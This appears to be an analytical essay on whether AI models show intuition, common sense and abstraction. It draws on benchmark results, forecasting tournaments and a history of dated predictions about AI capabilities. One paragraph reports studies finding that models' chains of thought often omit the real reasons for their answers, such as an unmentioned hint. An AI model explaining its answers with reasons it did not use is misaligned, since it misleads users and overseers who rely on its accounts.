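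*Broken Chains* (Su, Purushothaman and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent commercial models on problems from the HMMT, a competition run by students at Harvard and MIT. When told to answer directly, GPT-5.1, Grok 4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored only 3% to 10%. Gemini 3 Flash scored 50%, which would be remarkable for a single pass, but Su and colleagues relied mainly on the prompt to prevent step-by-step reasoning and don't report checking for hidden reasoning. They also don't give the number of problems, though the percentages fit a set of 30, in which case 3% is a single problem.

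In the same study, models could do worse with an unfinished chain of reasoning than with none. Gemini got 67% of AIME problems right when it answered directly, but 17% when the software cut its chain to a tenth of the normal length. An interrupted model may have only a partial calculation, whereas one that answers directly can give its first guess.

### Forecasting

Forecasting requires judgement because, unlike in mathematics, no rules determine the right answer to questions such as whether a European country will restrict the building of data centres by September. The answers do not exist when the forecasts are due, so they can't be in a model's training data.

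The Brier score is a common way to mark such forecasts. For each question, it is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose there are ten questions, and a forecaster gives five events an 80% chance and the other five a 20% chance. Four of the likely events happen, and so does one of the unlikely ones. The eight expected outcomes score 0.2², or 0.04 each, and the two surprises score 0.8², or 0.64 each, for an average of 0.16. Two other forecasters could have answered the same questions like this:

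| Forecasts | Average Brier score |
| --- | --- |
| 50% for every event | 0.25 |
| 80% for five events, 20% for the others | 0.16 |
| 95% for the same five events, 5% for the others | 0.18 |

A forecaster is calibrated if events they give an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. The forecaster who always answers 50% is calibrated here, since half of the events happened, but can't tell likely events from unlikely ones. The forecaster who answers 95% or 5% can tell them apart but is overconfident, and scores worse than the one who made the same distinctions with less extreme probabilities.

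When Metaculus (2026), a forecasting platform, launched its FutureEval benchmark in February, its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI models. Metaculus projected that AI would overtake its wider community by April and the professionals by mid-2027. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that in September an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, and people came third and fourth. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute had suggested that AI had matched superforecasters, the people with the best forecasting records, on ForecastBench, a changing set of questions.

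*Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, describes recent tournaments as "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head competitions. It also explains that parity on ForecastBench means the difference between AI and skilled people was too small to detect, which doesn't show that they are equally good. Rankings also don't show whether the winner was calibrated. Telling the Future says that AI forecasters are sometimes overconfident and sometimes misapply probability, though people make these mistakes too.

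AI forecasting systems are good evidence that AI can make useful judgements, but they don't answer at once. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a system from the company FutureSearch that took five minutes to answer a question. Within the first two minutes, it had started three helper programs and read 16 websites. *Telling the Future* argues that AI's judgement is generally worse than people's, but that AI makes up for this with research, doing in half an hour what would take the blog's writer a week. If so, success in forecasting may show that analysis can replace intuition rather than that the models have intuition. Developers could test this by giving a model the same questions with and without time for research.

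AI forecasters can also practise on past events. Developers give a system only the information available before an election, compare its forecast with the result, change its instructions and try again. People can't practise this way on elections whose results they remember. The method provides the quick feedback that Kahneman and Klein require for trustworthy intuition and that long-range forecasters usually lack. It works only if the model's training data doesn't already contain the result.

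### Choosing research ideas

Research taste, the ability to sense which ideas are worth pursuing, is harder to test than forecasting because nobody learns how the abandoned ideas would have turned out. GPT-6 Astra's solutions to open problems aren't evidence of taste, because mathematicians chose the problems.

The question that Astral Codex Ten gave to FutureSearch's system comes closer to a test of taste. It was about a new project to end respiratory infections, and how likely the rate of colds was to halve by 2040. The system answered 7%, mentioning that more than 200 viruses cause colds and that few people would bother with regular nasal sprays for a mild illness. These reasons are sensible, but nobody can score the forecast for years.

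Choosing an idea also requires a conditional forecast, which estimates what will happen if someone makes a particular choice. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts there thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters on such questions. Even a correct conditional forecast could mislead a research manager, because if the best laboratories tend to pick a certain method, projects that use it will often succeed whether or not the method is good.

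A better test would use pairs of ideas that researchers had already tried but not yet published. For each pair, models and experts would estimate the probability that one idea had worked better than the other, and their Brier scores would show who had better taste. To test for intuition in particular, both would have to answer quickly and without looking anything up.

### Whether this is intuition

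A direct answer from a language model fits Simon's account of intuition fairly well. The question acts as a cue, the network's weights link it to something learned, and the model answers without writing out any steps. GPT-4's answers to the reworded trick questions were fast, learned and right 88% of the time. Hagendorff and colleagues stress that the network works differently from a brain, but that difference doesn't matter on this functional view.

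Similar mistakes are weaker evidence that models and people work alike, because the same mistake can have different causes. Song and colleagues list several biases that models share with people, such as giving too much weight to the first number they see or changing their answer when someone rephrases the question. Models can pick up these biases from human writing, or from human raters during later training. But some of their sensitivity to the order of information comes from the design of transformers, in which each position can use only the text before it.

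One objection to calling these answers intuition is that a model can't tell when a question is outside its experience. In the rotation puzzles, the Qwen models named an orientation even though they were almost always wrong, but the software forced an answer, which weakens this evidence. People also feel confident about bad hunches, so the objection can't be a reason to deny intuition to machines alone. It is a good reason not to trust a hunch on an unfamiliar kind of question. Testers can at least use a language model's word probabilities to check its calibration on thousands of short answers, though good calibration on familiar questions doesn't guarantee good calibration on unfamiliar ones.

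Another objection is that models explain their answers with reasons they didn't use. He and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2025 which found that chains of thought often leave out the real reasons for an answer. This is compatible with their own finding that models need their chains, since a model could do all of its arithmetic in the chain but choose its method because of a hint in the question that it never mentions. Experts do something similar when they justify a hunch afterwards, and Simon's cook couldn't explain hers at all. Users therefore have a reason to check a model's answer separately from its explanation, but a false explanation doesn't show that the answer wasn't intuitive.

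## Forecasts of when machines would have each ability

A Brier score needs an event that either happens by a certain date or doesn't. "Machines will have common sense by 2030" can't be scored this way, because people could argue for years about whether it had come true. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 prediction be graded?"), makes this complaint about the *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich. The last of its nine predictions is "AGI 2027", with no definition. Benaich grades his predictions, and of last year's ten he counted two as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. If a prediction has several conditions, he requires all of them, but "AGI 2027" has no conditions for him to check.

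Most people who give dates forecast a stand-in for abstraction, common sense or intuition, such as a benchmark score, a victory at a game, or general AI, which would presumably include all three. Even if they get the date right, the event may turn out not to have required the ability.

### Abstraction

Most forecasts about abstraction predict ARC scores. One exception is Chollet's 2024 remark that OpenAI had "basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years". *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) presents the remark as a criticism of the industry's focus on large language models. Nobody can score this claim, because it compares the real world with one in which the industry made different choices.

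Later that year, o3-preview scored 76% on ARC-AGI-1. Willison (2024) quotes Chollet as saying that "all intuition about AI capabilities" would need updating. GPT-3 had scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o 5% in 2024. A straight line through those scores would have reached 76% in about 2081. The line was misleading even before o3-preview, since Greenblatt's system had already used GPT-4o to solve half of the public puzzles.

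In his report on o3-preview for ARC Prize, Chollet suggested that o3 might score below 30% on the upcoming ARC-AGI-2, even with a lot of compute. The version of o3 that OpenAI released scored about 3%, but within a year of the benchmark's release the best verified score was over 80%.

Alberto wrote in July 2026, half in jest, that extending the line on the chart would show ARC-AGI-3 saturated by the end of the year. The best OpenAI score had risen from 0.43% to 7.8% in about three months. Adding the same number of points every three months would give roughly 23% by the end of December, while multiplying by the same factor would pass 100% in October. Astra's 62.7% on the Standard harness in September fell between these two projections, and its 99.9% with the Provider Adapter came before Alberto's end-of-year date.

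Alberto also thought that reaching 50% now depended on scaffolding (the harness) and no longer on greater intelligence. That was only partly right, since better memory settings helped Sol a lot, but Astra passed 50% without its developer's memory features.

| Who | When | Forecast | Due | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chollet | December 2024 | o3 might score under 30% on ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 | Right, about 3% |
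| Alberto | July 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 saturated by the end of the year | 31 December 2026 | Not yet due; 62.7% or 99.9% in September, depending on the harness |
| Metaculus | October 2026 | Best ARC-AGI-2 score before 2027 will be 96.5% | 31 December 2026 | Not yet due; OpenAI reported 95.0% in September |

The Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance that the score would be below 94.4%, which is lower than the score OpenAI says it has already achieved. Some of them probably expect that an unverified score won't count.

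### Common sense

Lenat's team allowed ten years from 1984 to build Cyc, a system meant to have common sense. In 1986 he estimated that this would take about 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. He hoped that by the mid-1990s Cyc would have enough knowledge to learn mostly by reading. Decades later, its developers were still entering knowledge by hand, while language models had learned by reading without needing Cyc.

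The Winograd challenge came with no forecast of when a machine would pass, but its creators expected that passing would require common sense. Leora Morgenstern, one of the organisers, told Communications of the ACM that "this is not the case". A large enough collection of sentences turned out to contain the statistics needed to resolve the pronouns. She conceded that these statistics reflect some common-sense knowledge, but said the systems still couldn't connect ideas that are far apart in the text or that nobody has written down.

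The pace of progress also surprised the US defence research agency DARPA. It started a four-year programme on machine common sense in 2019, and some teams reached most of its goals for existing benchmarks in about a year. Matt Turek, who ran the programme, credited large language models but said the results didn't mean the models had learned common sense. He thought tests in which systems write their own answers would be more informative than multiple-choice tests, though much harder to score.

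A University of Southern California researcher whose team worked in that programme wrote in Freethink's *It's hard to give AI common sense, but we're making progress* that there was no telling whether machine common sense was "five years away, or 50". He had just described how GPT-3 continued a story about someone who adds a little grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice: "drink it. You are now dead." He also thought that research on transformers was already bringing diminishing returns, a view that has not held up well, as GPT-4 later did much better than GPT-3 on WinoGrande. The article dates from about 2021, so the five years are roughly up, but he named no test that would show whether machines now have common sense. He wanted a machine to show planning, creative problem-solving and negotiation, among other skills, before anyone claimed success.

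LeCun's best-known forecast, made on Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022, was that a model trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, even if it were a "GPT-5000". By 2023, language models could answer questions about this example correctly. The example had been online for a year by then, so the models may have seen it in training, and a right answer in words doesn't show that a model could predict the movement from a video. But LeCun had said that no text could teach a model this, and his example was too easy to support that claim. In January 2025 he predicted that within three to five years language models would no longer be the central part of AI systems.

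In 2022 Marcus offered to bet Elon Musk $100,000 that AI would not manage three of five tasks by 2029, including explaining what is going on in a film and working as a competent cook in any kitchen. Musk didn't take the bet. In December 2024 Marcus made a smaller bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, about ten tasks that range from following an unseen film to making Nobel-level discoveries. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity; otherwise Brundage gives $20,000. Brundage would need to be about 91% confident of winning to expect to break even, though people may accept poor odds when the money goes to charity. The bet could also be a poor test of common sense. Brundage would lose if AI understood every film perfectly but failed three of the other tasks, and some of those, like the Nobel-level discoveries, require far more than common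 sense.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks published a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has scored them every year since. Several give only the earliest year he thinks something could happen. He predicted that a robot that seems as intelligent and attentive as a dog would not appear before 2048, and that one that understands people as a six-year-old does would not appear in his lifetime. Such a forecast is wrong only if the event happens sooner, so it can't show that he was too optimistic. He thought a laboratory robot that could get around almost any American home, including its steps and clutter, could appear in 2026 at the earliest. Physical Intelligence's robots did chores in unfamiliar homes in 2025, but they run on wheels and can't climb steps.

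| Who | When | Forecast | Due | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lenat | 1984 | Cyc's common-sense knowledge in ten years | 1994 | Missed |
| DARPA | 2019 | Programme's benchmark goals in four years | 2023 | Most reached in about a year |
| Researcher in Freethink | About 2021 | Common sense in five years, or 50 | About 2026 or 2071 | No agreed test |
| LeCun | January 2022 | Text alone will never teach that objects move with a table | None | Models could answer the question by 2023 |
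| LeCun | January 2025 | Language models lose their central place | 2028 to 2030 | Not yet due |
| Marcus | 2022 | AI will do at most two of five tasks | 2029 | Not yet due |
| Brundage, against Marcus | December 2024 | AI will do at least eight of ten tasks | End of 2027 | Not yet due |
| Brooks | January 2018 | No robot as intelligent as a dog before 2048 | 2048 | Not yet due |

### Intuition

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had built some of the first AI programs, claimed in a lecture in November 1957 that intuition, insight and learning were "no longer exclusive possessions of humans". They predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules barred it, and that a computer would prove an important new theorem. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, 40 years after the lecture. The second prediction took almost as long to be met, if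 one counts the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s that a program proved in 1996.

Hubert Dreyfus attacked these predictions in a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, pointing out how badly programs still played chess. Two years later, Mac Hack beat him. His critics were delighted, but Dreyfus replied that he had described the programs of the time and never said that a computer could not play well. His main claim was that rules could not capture how experts see a position, which the match didn't test because he was not an expert.

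In 1968 David Levy, a Scottish chess master, bet the AI researchers John McCarthy and Donald Michie that no program would beat him at chess within ten years. He won the bet in 1978, then lost to a program called Deep Thought in 1989. The inventor Ray Kurzweil made a more accurate forecast in 1990, when he predicted that a computer would beat the world champion by about 1998.

After Deep Blue's victory at chess, doubters turned to Go. In July 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that it might take a hundred years or even longer for a computer to beat people at Go. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the best Go programs, guessed "maybe ten years", but AlphaGo took less than two years. Lee Sedol had expected to win his match against AlphaGo 5–0 or 4–1, but he lost 4–1.

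A 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers, which the research group AI Impacts helped to run, included a harder version of the same task. The program would have to beat the best players after training on only as many games as they had played. The median answer was roughly 18 years, or about 2034. This version is closer to Chollet's idea of intelligence, and AlphaGo is far from meeting its training limit because it practiced on millions of games.

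| Who | When | Forecast | Due | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simon and Newell | 1957 | Computer chess champion in ten years | 1967 | 30 years late |
| Levy | 1968 | No program will beat him in ten years | 1978 | Right |
| Kurzweil | 1990 | Computer beats the chess champion by about 1998 | 1998 | Right, 1997 |
| Hut | 1997 | A hundred years or more for Go | 2097 or later | Happened in 2016 |
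| Coulom | 2014 | Perhaps ten years for Go | 2024 | Happened in 2016 |
| Researchers in the 2016 survey | 2016 | Go with a human amount of practice | About 2034 | Not yet due |
| Metaculus | June 2026 | 98% chance that AI beats a team of professional forecasters | Before 2030 | Not yet due |

The last forecast concerns judgement outside games, though a victory wouldn't be clear evidence of intuition, because forecasting systems do research before they answer.

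### General AI

Metaculus runs two long-standing questions about general AI, and the easier one does include a Winograd-type test. Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* lists four requirements for a single system, which forecasters now refer to as weakly general AI:

- pass a Turing test hard enough to win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for chatbots;
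- score at least 90% on WinoGrande or a similar test;
- reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics part of the SAT, an American school exam, from images of its pages;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

In February 2026, Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reported a claim by the business professor Ethan Mollick that language models had met the first three requirements and only the Atari game was left. He credited GPT-3 with passing the Winograd test, but its scores of 88.3% on the original sentences and 77.7% on WinoGrande are both below the required 90%. Newer models may well have passed that threshold. However, a single system must meet all four requirements, so it isn't enough for different models to meet different ones.

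If Mollick is broadly right, the forecast date now depends mostly on when a system can meet the requirement for the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The hundred-hour limit makes this partly a test of efficient learning, as in ARC-AGI-3, but the game is famous, and a language model's training data could have included complete guides to it.

The median forecast on Metaculus for the first weakly general AI system has moved back and forth. According to t3n's *Was bringt die KI der Zukunft?*, the 2023 median was January 2026, about 25 years earlier than the 2020 forecast. That date has passed, and so has 14 October 2026, the median Metaculus showed when 1,581 people had answered. When 1,674 people had answered, Metaculus's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) gave 19 April 2027. In Metaculus's list of June 2026 the median was 23 June 2028, and in October it was 3 September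 2027. A median leaves a 50% chance of a later date, so one missed median doesn't show that the forecasters were badly calibrated.

The harder Metaculus question also requires success in a long Turing test with hostile judges, high scores on exams and programming problems, and a robot that can assemble a complicated model car. It does not include a Winograd-type test.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel defines AGI in economic terms. As Lee summarises it, AI must outperform the top tenth of professionals in 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. The experts gave an 80% chance that AGI will arrive before 2100, and their median date if it does is 2050. Their median without that condition would be later.

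In 2023, AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2047. They gave the same chance of every occupation being fully automatable by 2116. The two events sound almost the same, so the 69-year gap suggests that the wording of the question affected the forecasts more than the researchers' knowledge of the subject did.

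Company leaders give much earlier dates. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expects AGI in 2028 or 2029, although in December 2025 he had said five to ten years (Tom's Guide, *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*). He also says AI still lacks continuous learning, reliable memory and consistent reasoning. In 2024, Elon Musk expected AI to be smarter than any person by the end of 2025, but in January 2026 he changed this to the end of 2026 or 2027 (Free Press Journal, *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028*).

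| Who | When | What has to happen | Forecast date | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simon | 1965 | Machines can do any work a person can | 1985 | Missed |
| Metaculus, in t3n | 2023 | The four tests | January 2026 | Not met by the median date |
| Musk | 2024 | Smarter than any person | End of 2025 | Missed; he later gave new dates |
| Metaculus | October 2026 | The four tests | 3 September 2027 | Not yet due |
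| Metaculus | October 2026 | The harder tests, with a robot | 8 November 2030 | Not yet due |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Spring 2026 | Outperform top professionals in most non-physical work | 2050 | Not yet due |
| AI Impacts | 2023 | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2047 | Not yet due |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | AGI | 2028 or 2029 | Not yet due |
| Benaich | October 2026 | AGI, undefined | 2027 | Not yet due |

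None of these dates is a forecast for abstraction, common sense or intuition alone. A system could have excellent common sense and fail the harder Metaculus question because its robot hand drops a screw, or fail the institute's because it costs six times as much as a person. It could also pass either by slow, expensive search, with little of what Simon called intuition. The blogger Zvi reviewed the latest forecasts in November in *Quickly, There's No Time*, but he was mostly concerned with a different milestone, AI that can fully automate AI research. He gave it a bit less than a 50% chance in 2027. It would matter enormously for the economy, but it needn't involve everyday common sense.

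### Errors in both directions

The early optimists had small programs that worked, and they assumed the remaining work would be similar. Lenat's estimate works out to about 700 rules per person per year, or three each working day, which sounds manageable. Cyc's research version eventually held five million facts, 20 times his target. Most of these were simpler than the rules he had in mind, but the comparison still suggests that he misjudged more than the speed of the work. Nobody knew how many rules common sense needs, or whether any number would be enough. Simon and Newell misjudged only the timing, since faster computers and better programs did succeed at chess, but much later than the two expected.

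Recent forecasters have mostly erred the other way. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most, and that AI experts and he himself had also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and he suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months. This is useful advice for benchmarks and products, but it rests on only 18 months of unusually fast progress. The same rule would have failed for Lenat's 1984 forecast, because it would have predicted that Cyc would be finished by 2014 at the latest.

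Part of the pessimism comes from how benchmarks work. ARC Prize says that ARC-AGI-3 requires exploration, modelling, goal-setting and planning. As a rough illustration, suppose a model must succeed at all four to finish a game. With an independent 30% chance at each, it finishes 0.8% of games, and with a 90% chance at each, it finishes 66%. Tripling the chance of success at each skill multiplies the score by 81. Someone who watches only the score will see almost no progress for years and then a sudden jump.

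These errors are about timing. Another problem is that machines passed the chess and Winograd tests without settling whether they had the ability in question. Deep Blue relied on enormous search and very little on recognition, so it fulfilled the chess prediction without confirming the claim about intuition that came with it. A forecaster can reduce this problem by naming a second test before a machine passes the first. For ARC, the second test could require a model to solve all ten test grids for each rule in Mondorf and colleagues' new puzzles. The best model they tested did this for 23% of the puzzles. A prediction that some model will reach 80% by the end of 2027 would be easy to score, and much harder to fulfil with a rule that works only by coincidence.
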